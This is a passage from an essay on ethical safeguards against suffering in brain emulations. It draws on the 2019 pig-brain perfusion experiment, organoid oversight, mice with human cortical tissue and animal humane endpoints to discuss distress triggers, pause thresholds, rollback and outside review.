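The harmless tests can measure specificity, because builders can run the emulation in comfortable conditions and count the false alarms. Sensitivity is harder to measure directly, because they need runs in which the emulation is in distress, and they may have to cause that distress themselves. Even with those runs, the estimate would be rough. If the indicator caught 16 of 20 distressing trials, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. Builders could instead use the sensitivity measured in living animals, but that assumes the emulation is faithful, which is what they were trying to establish.

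Researchers who grow cerebral organoids, small pieces of brain tissue made from stem cells, face a similar dilemma. In *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, McKeown (2023) considers deliberately creating conscious organoids to find out when consciousness begins, so that later researchers could avoid it. This might reduce suffering overall, but the experiments could cause the harm they are meant to prevent. McKeown rejects the plan because useful medical research may need tissue complex enough to suffer, and some studies may need to cause stress. He would accept that risk and continue the research for the sake of patients.

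That argument depends on large medical benefits, which an early emulation may not offer. Builders can also do more than organoid researchers to limit the harm. They know what the original brain did, they can find many faults with harmless disturbances, and they can restart from a saved state to get as much data as possible from one brief stimulus. Living animals would still bear some of the burden. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg says that developing accurate virtual laboratory animals will probably require experiments on real ones.

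A volunteer for human emulation could agree before the scan to let the emulation feel a few seconds of mild heat, and the emulation could confirm or withdraw that consent once it understood questions. Its ratings of the heat would give some direct evidence of sensitivity to mild pain. The builders would have to extrapolate to agony or panic unless they were willing to cause those too.

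## The pig-brain perfusion experiment of 2019

Distress indicators are hard to validate in a brain that may not be working properly. One alternative is to act on signs that the brain might be conscious, whether or not it seems to be suffering. A Yale University team took this approach when it restored circulation and some cell functions in the brains of slaughtered pigs four hours after death (Vrselja, Daniele et al., 2019, *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*). The team planned to cool or anaesthetise any brain whose electrical activity suggested returning awareness.

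### Six hours on the machine

The brains came from pigs six to eight months old that had been killed for food at slaughterhouses. The researchers used about 300 brains, including those used to develop the method, and the main results come from 32. Four hours after each death, they connected the arteries that supply the brain to a machine called BrainEx. It pumped fluid through the blood vessels in pulses, like a heart, while adding oxygen and filtering out waste. The brain warmed to body temperature over about two hours, and the experiment ended after six hours.

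The fluid carried oxygen on haemoglobin, as blood does, but contained no blood cells and could not clot. It also contained drugs that protect cells from dying and others that block neural activity.

The fluid reached even the smallest vessels, and the vessels widened in response to a drug that widens them in living animals. The brain's immune cells reacted to a bacterial toxin. The brains used oxygen at about the normal rate and glucose somewhat faster than normal. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, neurons were about as numerous as in brains preserved an hour after death. Brains that received a simpler fluid swelled and broke down, and by the sixth hour nothing flowed through them.

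To find out whether neurons could still fire, the researchers cut thin slices from the hippocampus, a step that washed out the blockers, and recorded from five cells. All five fired repeatedly when stimulated. The cells also received spontaneous signals from their neighbours, so some synapses still worked.

### The precautions

The researchers had several safeguards against suffering. Their surgery cut the nerves that could have carried injury signals to the brain. Distress could still have started in the brain itself, but the blockers in the fluid made any organised brain activity less likely.

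They also watched for electrical activity before they started the pump, during warming and until the end. They used the kind of monitor that anaesthetists use during surgery, and a grid of 20 electrodes laid directly on the brain's surface. If either had detected activity across the brain, they would have cooled the brain to slow its metabolism, given it a general anaesthetic, or both, until the recording was flat again. They kept the anaesthetic within reach throughout.

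The recordings stayed flat in every experiment, so the team never had to intervene. According to Medical Xpress (2019), everyone involved had agreed in advance that experiments with revived global activity could not go ahead without clear ethical standards and institutional oversight. Vrselja and colleagues likewise wanted more extensive ethical review of any attempt to keep such activity going. Their rule therefore required the team to stop and ask, and left open whether someone might later approve such an experiment.

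### Why they did not wait for a sign of pain

A perfused brain has no facial expressions or behaviour to observe, and nobody has calibrated a neural signature of pain for a pig's brain that has spent four hours without oxygen. Even a good pain signature would miss fear. But all distress requires consciousness, so a trigger that reliably detects consciousness will also fire during any kind of distress.

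Suppose that 100 of 1,000 perfused brains regain awareness, and 20 of those are in distress (the numbers are invented). A pain indicator that works in 60 per cent of distressed brains would detect 12 of the 20. An awareness indicator that works in 95 per cent of aware brains, distressed or not, would detect 19. It would also lead researchers to stop 76 experiments on aware brains that are not in distress. This was not a drawback for the Yale team, because they did not want any of the brains to be aware.

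The rule was also easy to apply, because deciding whether a recording is flat takes much less judgement than deciding whether a pattern of activity means pain. Anaesthetists' monitors can fail to detect awareness during surgery, but the Yale team only had to distinguish some activity from none.

With the cortex silent and blockers in the fluid, awareness was very unlikely, but the flat recordings alone could not exclude it. Surface electrodes pick up little from deep structures, including the brainstem regions that Fanselow and Pennington think help to generate fear. A 2020 review, *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain*, concluded that the recordings ruled out a recovery of consciousness, which is slightly too strong.

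### What the precautions cost

The precautions left the main scientific question unanswered. There are at least three possible reasons why the recordings stayed flat. Four hours without oxygen may have destroyed the brain's ability to coordinate its cells. Six hours may have been too short for recovery, since earlier animal studies found that the longer a brain goes without blood, the longer its electrical activity takes to return. Or the blockers may have suppressed activity that would otherwise have returned. To find out, someone would have to perfuse brains for longer or leave out the blockers, and either might produce the awareness the team wanted to avoid.

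Much useful work does not require an active brain. Vrselja and colleagues suggest, for example, tracing long-range connections and studying how drugs spread through the tissue. But *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* (2021) considers eventual use in neurological intensive care, where doctors would want the patient to wake up. Research towards that goal would at some point have to restore the activity that the Yale team was ready to suppress.

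Other researchers have since tried to preserve electrical activity. In *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* (2024), they perfused isolated pig brains with a fluid based on whole blood, sometimes with a liver connected to the circuit, and monitored cortical activity to measure recovery. The Yale team's rule suited its own aims, and other laboratories did not have to adopt it.

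### Gaps in oversight

Yale's animal research committee did not oversee the experiment, because it was responsible only for live animals and the pigs were already dead. In a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, Nita Farahany, Henry Greely and Charles Giattino argued that the work had exposed a gap in the rules, which were not written for a brain that was neither clearly alive nor completely dead. Christine Grady, head of bioethics at the US National Institutes of Health's clinical centre, told Medical Xpress that ethicists had a duty to work with researchers on such problems as they arose. She also thought that using new tools to study brain injury and disease was an ethical imperative.

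Later writers have often appealed to the precautionary principle, which here means that uncertainty about whether something can suffer does not justify leaving it unprotected. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* (2025) applies the principle to the pig brains, and Birch and Browning (2020), in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, apply it to lab-grown brain tissue. The principle supports having some trigger but does not determine how sensitive the trigger should be.

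### Brain organoids

The same question arises for organoids, which have never been part of an animal. In November 2025 Greely and the Stanford neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca brought together about 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and others at Asilomar in California. The conference's report, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, puts the largest organoids at one to two million neurons, comparable to a bee's brain. It says they are unlikely to be conscious because they lack the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that many researchers think consciousness in mammals requires, and because they have no senses, muscles or body to regulate. But it also notes that many researchers now think honeybees may be sentient.

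Attendees proposed comparing organoids with simple animals and tracking features such as sustained rhythmic activity and responses to stimuli. They also wanted ethical review to become mandatory at certain combinations of size, complexity and function. The report leaves the choice of combinations to academic debate. Collins reports in *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research* that attendees feared "bright lines" would hold back treatments, and preferred a system that flags concerns and offers guidance. The current guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) require scientists only to report work on organoids in a dish, however complex the organoids are.

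Philosophers have proposed a working brainstem as a more definite trigger. If an organoid grows or connects to a brainstem that controls arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles, researchers should treat it as possibly sentient. They would then need an ethical review that weighs harms against benefits, or might have to stop making organoids of that type.

A model from Pașca's laboratory shows why a simpler trigger would not work. In 2025 his team joined four organoids, representing sensory neurons, spinal cord, thalamus and cortex, to imitate the route that injury signals travel. When they applied an irritant to the model, activity passed along the chain. The organoids also fired in synchrony, but this broke down when the cells lacked Nav1.7, the sodium channel whose loss leaves people unable to feel pain.

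A monitor for injury signals would raise an alarm whenever someone applied the irritant, although the model probably has nociception without a subject who feels pain. The Yale trigger would too, because the model has coordinated activity. That trigger made sense for a pig's brain, which had supported a conscious animal a few hours earlier. Coordinated firing is much weaker evidence of awareness in a few million cells that have never belonged to an animal.

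### Mice with human tissue in place of cortex

In September 2026 a group that included Pașca reported an experiment that makes even familiar signs of distress hard to interpret. NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) reports that the researchers bred mice without most of their cortex and replaced much of it with human cells, to create better models of brain disease. Lavazza (2026), in *When sentience becomes a moving target*, adds that the mice also lacked much of the hippocampus and had about half the usual amount of brain tissue, and that soon after birth each received four human cortical organoids, which grew and connected to the rest of the brain.

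The mice with human tissue pulled away from heat and touch about as much as normal mice did, and so did mice that had lost their cortex and received no organoids. Withdrawal is largely a reflex, so we can infer little from this about how much pain any of them felt. The mice with human tissue also spent less time in the centre of a dark chamber than either of the other groups, and stood on their hind legs less often than normal mice. Researchers usually interpret such behaviour as anxiety, but it might have another cause in animals with such unusual brains.

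Lavazza thinks the mice might suffer more than ordinary mice, lose the usual ways of showing it, or have unfamiliar experiences that nobody knows how to judge. In each case an observer could underestimate the harm. He recommends repeated welfare checks, with more cautious criteria for stopping as the human tissue matures. He also reports proposals by Farahany and Anil Seth to schedule checks at intervals fixed in advance and to let oversight committees change, pause or stop a study if the usual behavioural signs became less reliable.

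Under that proposal, a committee could halt an experiment because it could no longer tell whether the animals were suffering, even if none showed distress. This suits the mice better than the Yale rule, which is triggered by possible consciousness and would have stopped the work on the first day because the mice are awake and behaving.

Other scientists were less concerned about these particular mice. Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice* that the human tissue was still immature and that its activity resembled that of a developing brain. He noted that the researchers had taken ethical advice beforehand, and that ISSCR guidelines require extra expert review and continued monitoring for such transplants. But the tissue's immaturity is reassuring only until it develops further,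 and the mouse's own deeper brain structures may be able to produce distress without any human tissue.

### Using these triggers for an emulation

An early emulation resembles the perfused pig brain in several ways. It is a copy of a brain that was once conscious, it may have no working body, and its builders have no validated measure of its pain. The important difference is in what the researchers want. The Yale team could do its work with silent brains, whereas an emulation is supposed to reach organised activity, so under the Yale rule its builders would have to stop as soon as they succeeded. The other proposed triggers have similar problems:

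| Trigger | Proposed response | Effect on a whole-brain emulation of a mammal |
|---|---|---|
| Any activity across the brain | Suppress it and seek ethical review | Stops the first successful run |
| A working brainstem with sleep–wake cycles | Review, or a ban | Applies once the brainstem works, but not to an isolated cortex |
| A combination of size, complexity and function | Mandatory review | Depends on numbers that nobody has set |
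| Behavioural signs that have become unreliable | Change, pause or stop | Applies from the start, since faults make the signs unreliable |

A more selective measure of consciousness, such as the complexity index, would not solve this problem, because a successful emulation of an awake brain should score high on it too. Builders could still use a consciousness trigger to decide when they need outside approval. They would work only on parts of the brain, or on a whole brain with its activity suppressed, until a committee agreed to let them run the complete network without suppression.

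The Yale researchers kept the whole brain silent but tested its cells in slices, where the blockers had washed out. The builders of an emulation could similarly weaken every excitatory synapse in the full model, then copy out a small circuit, restore its normal strength and run it alone. This would show whether the circuit's neurons fire as they should, but like the Yale team, the builders would not learn how the whole brain behaves when active. A quiet whole-brain model might have no serious faults, or it might have a seizure once they restored the synapses.

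Builders of emulations also have a better emergency measure than an anaesthetic, which takes time to work and changes the brain. They can pause the program between steps without losing anything. But if the emulation is in pain when they pause it, it will still be in pain when they resume from the same state, so they would first have to restore an earlier state or repair the fault.

Once a committee has approved a full run, the consciousness trigger is no longer useful, because the builders already expect the emulation to show signs of consciousness. They then need limits on how much apparent distress they will accept and for how long, as animal laboratories do for living animals.

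## Humane endpoints for emulation runs

Before an experiment begins, animal laboratories decide which signs of suffering will end it, and they call these signs humane endpoints. NIH (2025), the American government's medical research agency, contrasts them with the experimental endpoint, which is when a study has met its scientific aims, and accepts that the humane endpoint may sometimes have to take priority. The equivalent for an emulation is a stopping rule, set before a run begins, that specifies which observations will pause or end the run.

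### Score sheets, guidance and law

Morton and Griffiths proposed in 1985 that staff record an animal's condition in numbers, according to *Assessing pain, suffering and distress in laboratory animals*. With the NC3Rs' *General welfare assessment score sheet* (2022), an observer gives the animal 0 to 3 points in each of five categories, which include its natural behaviour and its reaction to being provoked. If it scores 3 more than once, each 3 earns an extra point, so an animal with scores of 3, 3, 2, 0 and 0 gets 8 + 2 = 10. A total of 5 to 9 calls for careful monitoring and perhaps painkillers, 10 to 14 means the animal is suffering and needs relief, and at 15 or more staff should consider killing it.

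Numerical scores look more precise than they are. The US National Academies warn that different people often give the same animal different scores, and suggest that recording whether a sign is present or absent may be simpler.

The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Recognition, Assessment, and Use of Clinical Signs* (2000), written for chemical safety tests, lists typical triggers for humane endpoints. They include rapid weight loss, a sustained fall in body temperature, laboured breathing, persistent convulsions and being unable to reach food or water. Most signs do not justify killing an animal on their own, so staff should look for others and note how long each one lasts. In long studies, researchers can also pause the exposure or lower the dose.

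*Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) classifies procedures by severity. Inescapable electric shocks and forced swimming to exhaustion count as severe. The directive also requires researchers to replace death as an endpoint with earlier signs as far as possible. With rare exceptions, it bans procedures that cause severe suffering that is likely to last and cannot be relieved.

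Another of its rules, which would suit emulations well, forbids researchers from giving an animal a drug that stops it showing pain unless they also give it enough anaesthetic or painkiller. Builders who disconnect a virtual body's muscles while the pain pathways are still running do much the same thing as a researcher who breaks this rule.

### How well endpoints work in animals

Weight is a popular trigger because measuring it takes no judgement. Many laboratories kill a mouse that has lost 20 per cent of its body weight, although no official limit exists. In *Using weight loss to predict outcome and define a humane endpoint*, Brochut, Heinonen and colleagues (2024) checked such limits against ten years of records on 2,357 infected mice. A quarter of the mice that lost more than 30 per cent of their weight during influenza or a fungal infection survived. Mice that died of pneumococcus,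 a bacterium, had lost only about 15 per cent on average. A 20 per cent limit would have raised the death rate in the fungal infection from 35 to 59 per cent, because it would have killed mice that would have recovered. It would also have come too late for many mice with pneumococcus. Brochut and colleagues conclude that each infection needs its own limit. Different faults in an emulation may also need different limits.

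*Exploration of refined humane endpoints for melioidosis in BALB/c mice* (Harris, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) compares 66 possible endpoints using records of 556 mice with a bacterial disease. It recommends killing a mouse when it has lost 25 per cent of its weight or when its score for signs of illness averages at least 5 over 48 hours. This rule flagged every mouse that had died or reached the original endpoint, and correctly left 93 per cent of the others unflagged. The perfect sensitivity was partly to be expected, because the new limits were mostly stricter versions of the old ones. Harris and colleagues also found that a limit can be too strict. With a limit of 20 per cent weight loss, one of the studies would have missed a real difference between two antibiotics, and its mice would have suffered without any scientific benefit.

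Both teams could test their endpoints because some of the mice died. But death is not the same as distress, and neither study shows how many distressed mice an endpoint would miss. Builders of an emulation would lack even this imperfect check, because software does not die from injury. Without death to end it, an emulation's distress could also last as long as the computer kept running.

Staff often apply endpoints too late. In the studies that Harris and colleagues analysed, 13 of the 158 mice that died or reached the endpoint died before anyone could kill them humanely. More frequent checks probably help. In *Establishment of Early Endpoints in Mouse Total-Body Irradiation Model*, researchers weighed irradiated mice every day and found only 4 of 55 non-survivors already dead, compared with 25 of 109 in an earlier study with weekly weighing. Brochut and colleagues report that the mice that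 died between checks died mainly at night.

Some laboratories may not use endpoints. *'Invisible actors'* (Nunamaker and Reynolds, 2022) reviewed 400 papers on cancer in mice, all from journals that endorse guidelines for reporting animal research, and found that only 16 per cent described humane endpoints. Laboratories may use endpoints without reporting them, but in at least 39 per cent of the 290 papers that measured tumours under the skin, researchers let the tumours grow past the recommended limit without giving a scientific reason. An emulation's builders could also write a sensible stopping rule and then fail to follow it.

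### Triggers that an emulation could have

Most of the usual triggers depend on a living body. An emulation has no body temperature, coat or tumour to check. Its virtual body could have a weight, but a programmer would decide what made that weight fall. Behavioural signs are only partly usable. The NC3Rs sheet gives 3 points to an animal that is unusually still, and an emulation with weak motor output would get those points however it felt.

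A mouse that eats badly for a week loses weight even if nobody sees it leave its food, so its weight reflects what happened between checks. Harris and colleagues use another measure that accumulates over time, the "sign-day", which is a mouse's score for signs of illness multiplied by the number of days. A monitor could keep a similar total for an emulation, so that two hours at a distress score of 3 would count the same as six hours at a score of 1.

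The five triggers below are constructions from the cases of living animals, patients and fly models. They are not existing standards.

| Possible trigger | Reason to use it | How a fault could mislead the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Pain cells or a pain signature stay active for longer than a set time | In living animals and people, this activity accompanies pain | Runaway activity imitates it; a missing pathway hides it |
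| The emulation keeps trying to escape | Mice try less when researchers silence their pain cells | A programmed escape routine starts by itself; weak motor output prevents any attempt |
| It stops seeking rewards that the original animal sought | Loss of interest in rewards is a sign of low mood | Weak motor output or poor learning looks the same |
| Its activity resembles a seizure | Persistent convulsions are a trigger in animals | The emulation may be unconscious |
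| The monitoring signal disappears or stops changing | The monitor can no longer rule out distress | Only the recording software may have failed |

Failed escape attempts should be given more weight than successful ones. Under European rules, a procedure is mild if the animal briefly meets something unpleasant that it can avoid, and moderate if the animal tries to escape but can't and is likely to be moderately distressed. A monitor should therefore record whether each attempt succeeded. An emulated mouse that runs from a bright light into a dark box is behaving normally, but one that scratches at the same wall for an hour may need help.

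A seizure is a less certain sign of distress. The OECD guidance assumes that an unconscious animal feels no pain, and allows staff to wait to see whether it recovers. A seizure in an emulation may likewise involve no experience. But the builders would gain little by waiting, because a network in a seizure produces hardly any useful data except about the seizure itself, which they can study from the recording.

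The last trigger has a precedent in mice with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Contactless body temperature assessment for signalling humane endpoints in a mouse model*, researchers measured temperature with tags under the skin, but the tag reader did not work below 33.0°C. Some of the sickest mice fell below this limit and were recorded as 32.9°C, so the readings were least informative for the animals in the most danger.

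When a monitor detects no pain signal in an emulation, the emulation may be comfortable, its pain cells may have lost their inputs, or the recorder may have crashed. To help tell these apart, the monitor could play the emulation a harmless sound at regular intervals and check that the expected cells respond. The run would continue only while they did. This would catch a crashed recorder or a general failure, but not a fault that affected only the pain cells.

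### When to pause

A trigger needs a threshold. Let p be the probability that the emulation is in distress, H the cost of continuing if it is, and C the cost of pausing if it is not. Continuing then has an expected cost of p × H, and pausing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The builders should pause when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

If H is twenty times C, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. In the earlier example, the chance of distress after a quiet reading was 2.4 per cent for an emulation known to be faithful and 5.9 per cent for one with a 50 per cent chance of being broken. The builders can therefore let the faithful emulation continue but should pause the doubtful one. If an alarm sounds, they should pause either one.

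Nobody can measure H and C on the same scale, because one is suffering and the other is mostly delay. It helps to work out how large H would have to be to change the decision:

| Chance that the emulation is broken | Chance of distress after a quiet reading | Pause if H is more than about |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 40 times C |
| 10% | 3.1% | 32 times C |
| 50% | 5.9% | 16 times C |
| 100% | 10% | 9 times C |

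People who disagree about H can therefore still agree on what to do. Anyone who puts H between 16 and 40 times C would let the faithful emulation run and pause the one that has an even chance of being broken.

These probabilities assume that the emulation can feel. Someone who thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance of that would reduce 5.9 per cent to 0.59 per cent, and would pause only if H were more than about 170 times C. Builders who follow Sandberg's principle would not apply this discount. The discount isn't unreasonable, but builders who can choose its size could use it to justify ignoring almost any alarm. If they use one, someone outside the project should set it before the run.

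### Cheap pauses and fast runs

Ending an experiment on a mouse early usually means killing the mouse and losing data. Builders can save an emulation and continue later, so C is much lower for emulations. If C fell to a tenth of its former value, H would be 200 times C and the threshold would be about 0.5 per cent. Even a faithful emulation with a quiet reading would exceed that threshold, so builders could never run anything.

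The formula gives this result because it compares one pause with one decision to continue, and ignores what happens next. Builders pause to find something out, so C should include the cost of the inspection as well as the delay. The inspection must also be able to change their decision. Suppose H is twenty times C, and the builders pause an emulation with a 50 per cent chance of being broken. If they test it for the most likely faults and lower that chance to 10 per cent, the probability of distress falls from 5.9 to 3.1 per cent and they can resume. If the tests are inconclusive, they need better tests or a gentler experiment.

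The size of H depends on how long the distress lasts in the emulation's time. At 1,000 times real speed, one second in the laboratory is about 17 minutes for the emulation. The OECD's guidance recommends observing animals at least once a day, and at this speed the emulation goes through a day every 86 seconds. The trigger must therefore be automatic, as with Emma, and the builders should schedule its checks by the emulation's clock.

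### False alarms from repeated checks

An automatic trigger can check an emulation thousands of times in a run, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If each check has a specificity of 90 per cent, ten independent checks have a 65 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9¹⁰). To keep that chance at 10 per cent over 1,000 such checks, each would need a specificity of about 99.99 per cent.

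Clinical trials have the same problem. Researchers often check the results before a trial ends (an interim analysis) so that they can stop early if a treatment clearly works or does harm. If they test an ineffective treatment five times, at equal intervals, and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false positive each time, the overall risk is about 14 per cent. They therefore plan the number of analyses in advance and require stronger evidence at each one.

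A monitor can instead require an indicator to persist. Suppose each check has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, and the trigger fires only if at least two of three checks are positive. If the errors are independent, sensitivity rises to 90 per cent and specificity to 97 per cent. Harris and colleagues similarly found that averaging signs in mice over 48 hours gave fewer false alarms than a single score.

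Requiring a distress signal to persist across several checks helps rule out random noise. But waiting for more checks prolongs any real distress, so the monitor should space them closely. However, checks a millisecond apart will tend to make the same mistake, and a fault that keeps the pain cells active will make every check positive however far apart they are.

### After the pause

When an animal reaches a humane endpoint, Wayne State University's *Defining Humane Endpoints* requires researchers either to kill it humanely or to treat it and remove it from the study, temporarily or permanently. Builders of an emulation can inspect it, repair it, resume the run or delete it.

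Inspection is harmless as long as the program stays paused, because no time passes for the emulation. The builders should work from the recording of the moments before the alarm instead of running them again. A rerun might show whether the alarm was real, but if it was, the emulation would go through the distress a second time.

A repair must remove the cause of the distress without disabling the signals used to detect it. The builders can check this by giving the repaired emulation harmless stimuli and confirming that the monitored cells still respond as they did in the original animal. They can then resume the run slowly, with a lower threshold for stopping than before.

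Builders also have to choose which saved state to resume from. An alarm that is triggered only by persistent signs of distress will sound some time after the distress began, so the last state saved before the alarm may already include distress. Going back a few minutes may be enough for pain from a sudden fault, but if the emulation's mood has been sinking for days, the builders may have to go back weeks.

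Returning to an earlier state is called rolling back. Chomanski quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who write that the manager of a simulated world could "change the past by going back to a save point". Rolling back does reset the world's contents, and the emulation will remember nothing that came after the save. But the distress still happened, just as the surgical patients who signalled pain and then forgot it had still been in pain. Suppose the builders are investigating a fault that causes ten seconds of distress, and they rerun it 200 times. No copy will remember more than ten seconds of distress, but the builders will have caused more than half an hour of it.

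Rolling back the emulation prevents some harm, because it removes any fear or low mood that the episode would have left behind. The builders should therefore do it, but keep a running total of distress that they never reset. Similarly, European Union law requires researchers to take an animal's lifetime experience into account before they use it in a second experiment.

Pausing an emulation ends its distress as well as deleting it would and keeps other options open, so the usual reason for killing a suffering animal does not apply. Deleting a state saved during an agonising episode can still be sensible, because someone might run it by accident or out of malice. Deleting an emulated person could amount to killing, so the volunteer should say before the scan what the builders may do with saved copies.

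### Who should be able to stop a run

Animal laboratories divide the responsibility for ending suffering. The OECD's guidance asks that staff be able to reach someone with the authority to have an animal killed at any hour, including weekends. European Union law requires each laboratory to have people who must ensure that any unnecessary suffering in an experiment stops. It also requires a veterinarian and an animal-welfare body, but they mainly advise. None of this would protect an emulation, because the law covers only live vertebrates and live cephalopods, such as octopuses.

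Extending existing institutions might not be enough. Chomanski finds little evidence that ethics boards protect their current subjects. He also points out that the American Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the species laboratories use most, and that some scholars think officials enforce it too weakly. He worries that regulators, like builders, might put their own interests first.

For emulated people, Chomanski suggests competing protection agencies. The emulations would pay them from their earnings and could switch agencies if they got poor service. This could work for a finished emulation with a job, but an unfinished one, like a mouse, could not hire an agency. He also considers a contract made before the scan, for the case where the emulation would be the same person as the volunteer. Such a contract seems worth having even if the emulation would be someone else, since only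 the volunteer can arrange protection in advance.

Chomanski would let outsiders sue on behalf of emulated animals and keep part of the damages. That would give people a reason to look for mistreated emulations, though it would also let them profit from the mistreatment. He suggests that the builders' liability insurers might limit this problem. Insurers could also help by refusing to cover projects that lack automatic triggers and complete records.

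Lawsuits may deter neglect, but they are too slow to stop it. If a court took a month to order a halt, an emulation running at 1,000 times real speed would wait more than 80 subjective years. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* asks who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing and calls for oversight mechanisms to be set up before they are needed, which for a fast emulation must mean before the run begins.

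A reasonable arrangement would make it easier to pause a run than to resume one. The automatic trigger or any member of staff could pause a run without permission. Because the builders will usually want to continue, someone outside the project with access to all the records would have to agree before a run resumed after an alarm. This stricter rule is justified because distress caused by resuming mistakenly cannot be undone, while a mistaken pause can be made up for by running the program later.

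The outside reviewer could also be too cautious or too slow. The builders could ask for a written decision within a fixed time and appeal to a second reviewer, while the emulation stayed paused. They should publish their triggers and thresholds. *Reporting animal research*, a guide to writing up experiments, asks scientists to describe their humane endpoints even if no animal reached one. This matters just as much for an emulation, because a run without alarms should reassure readers only if they know what would have triggered an alarm.
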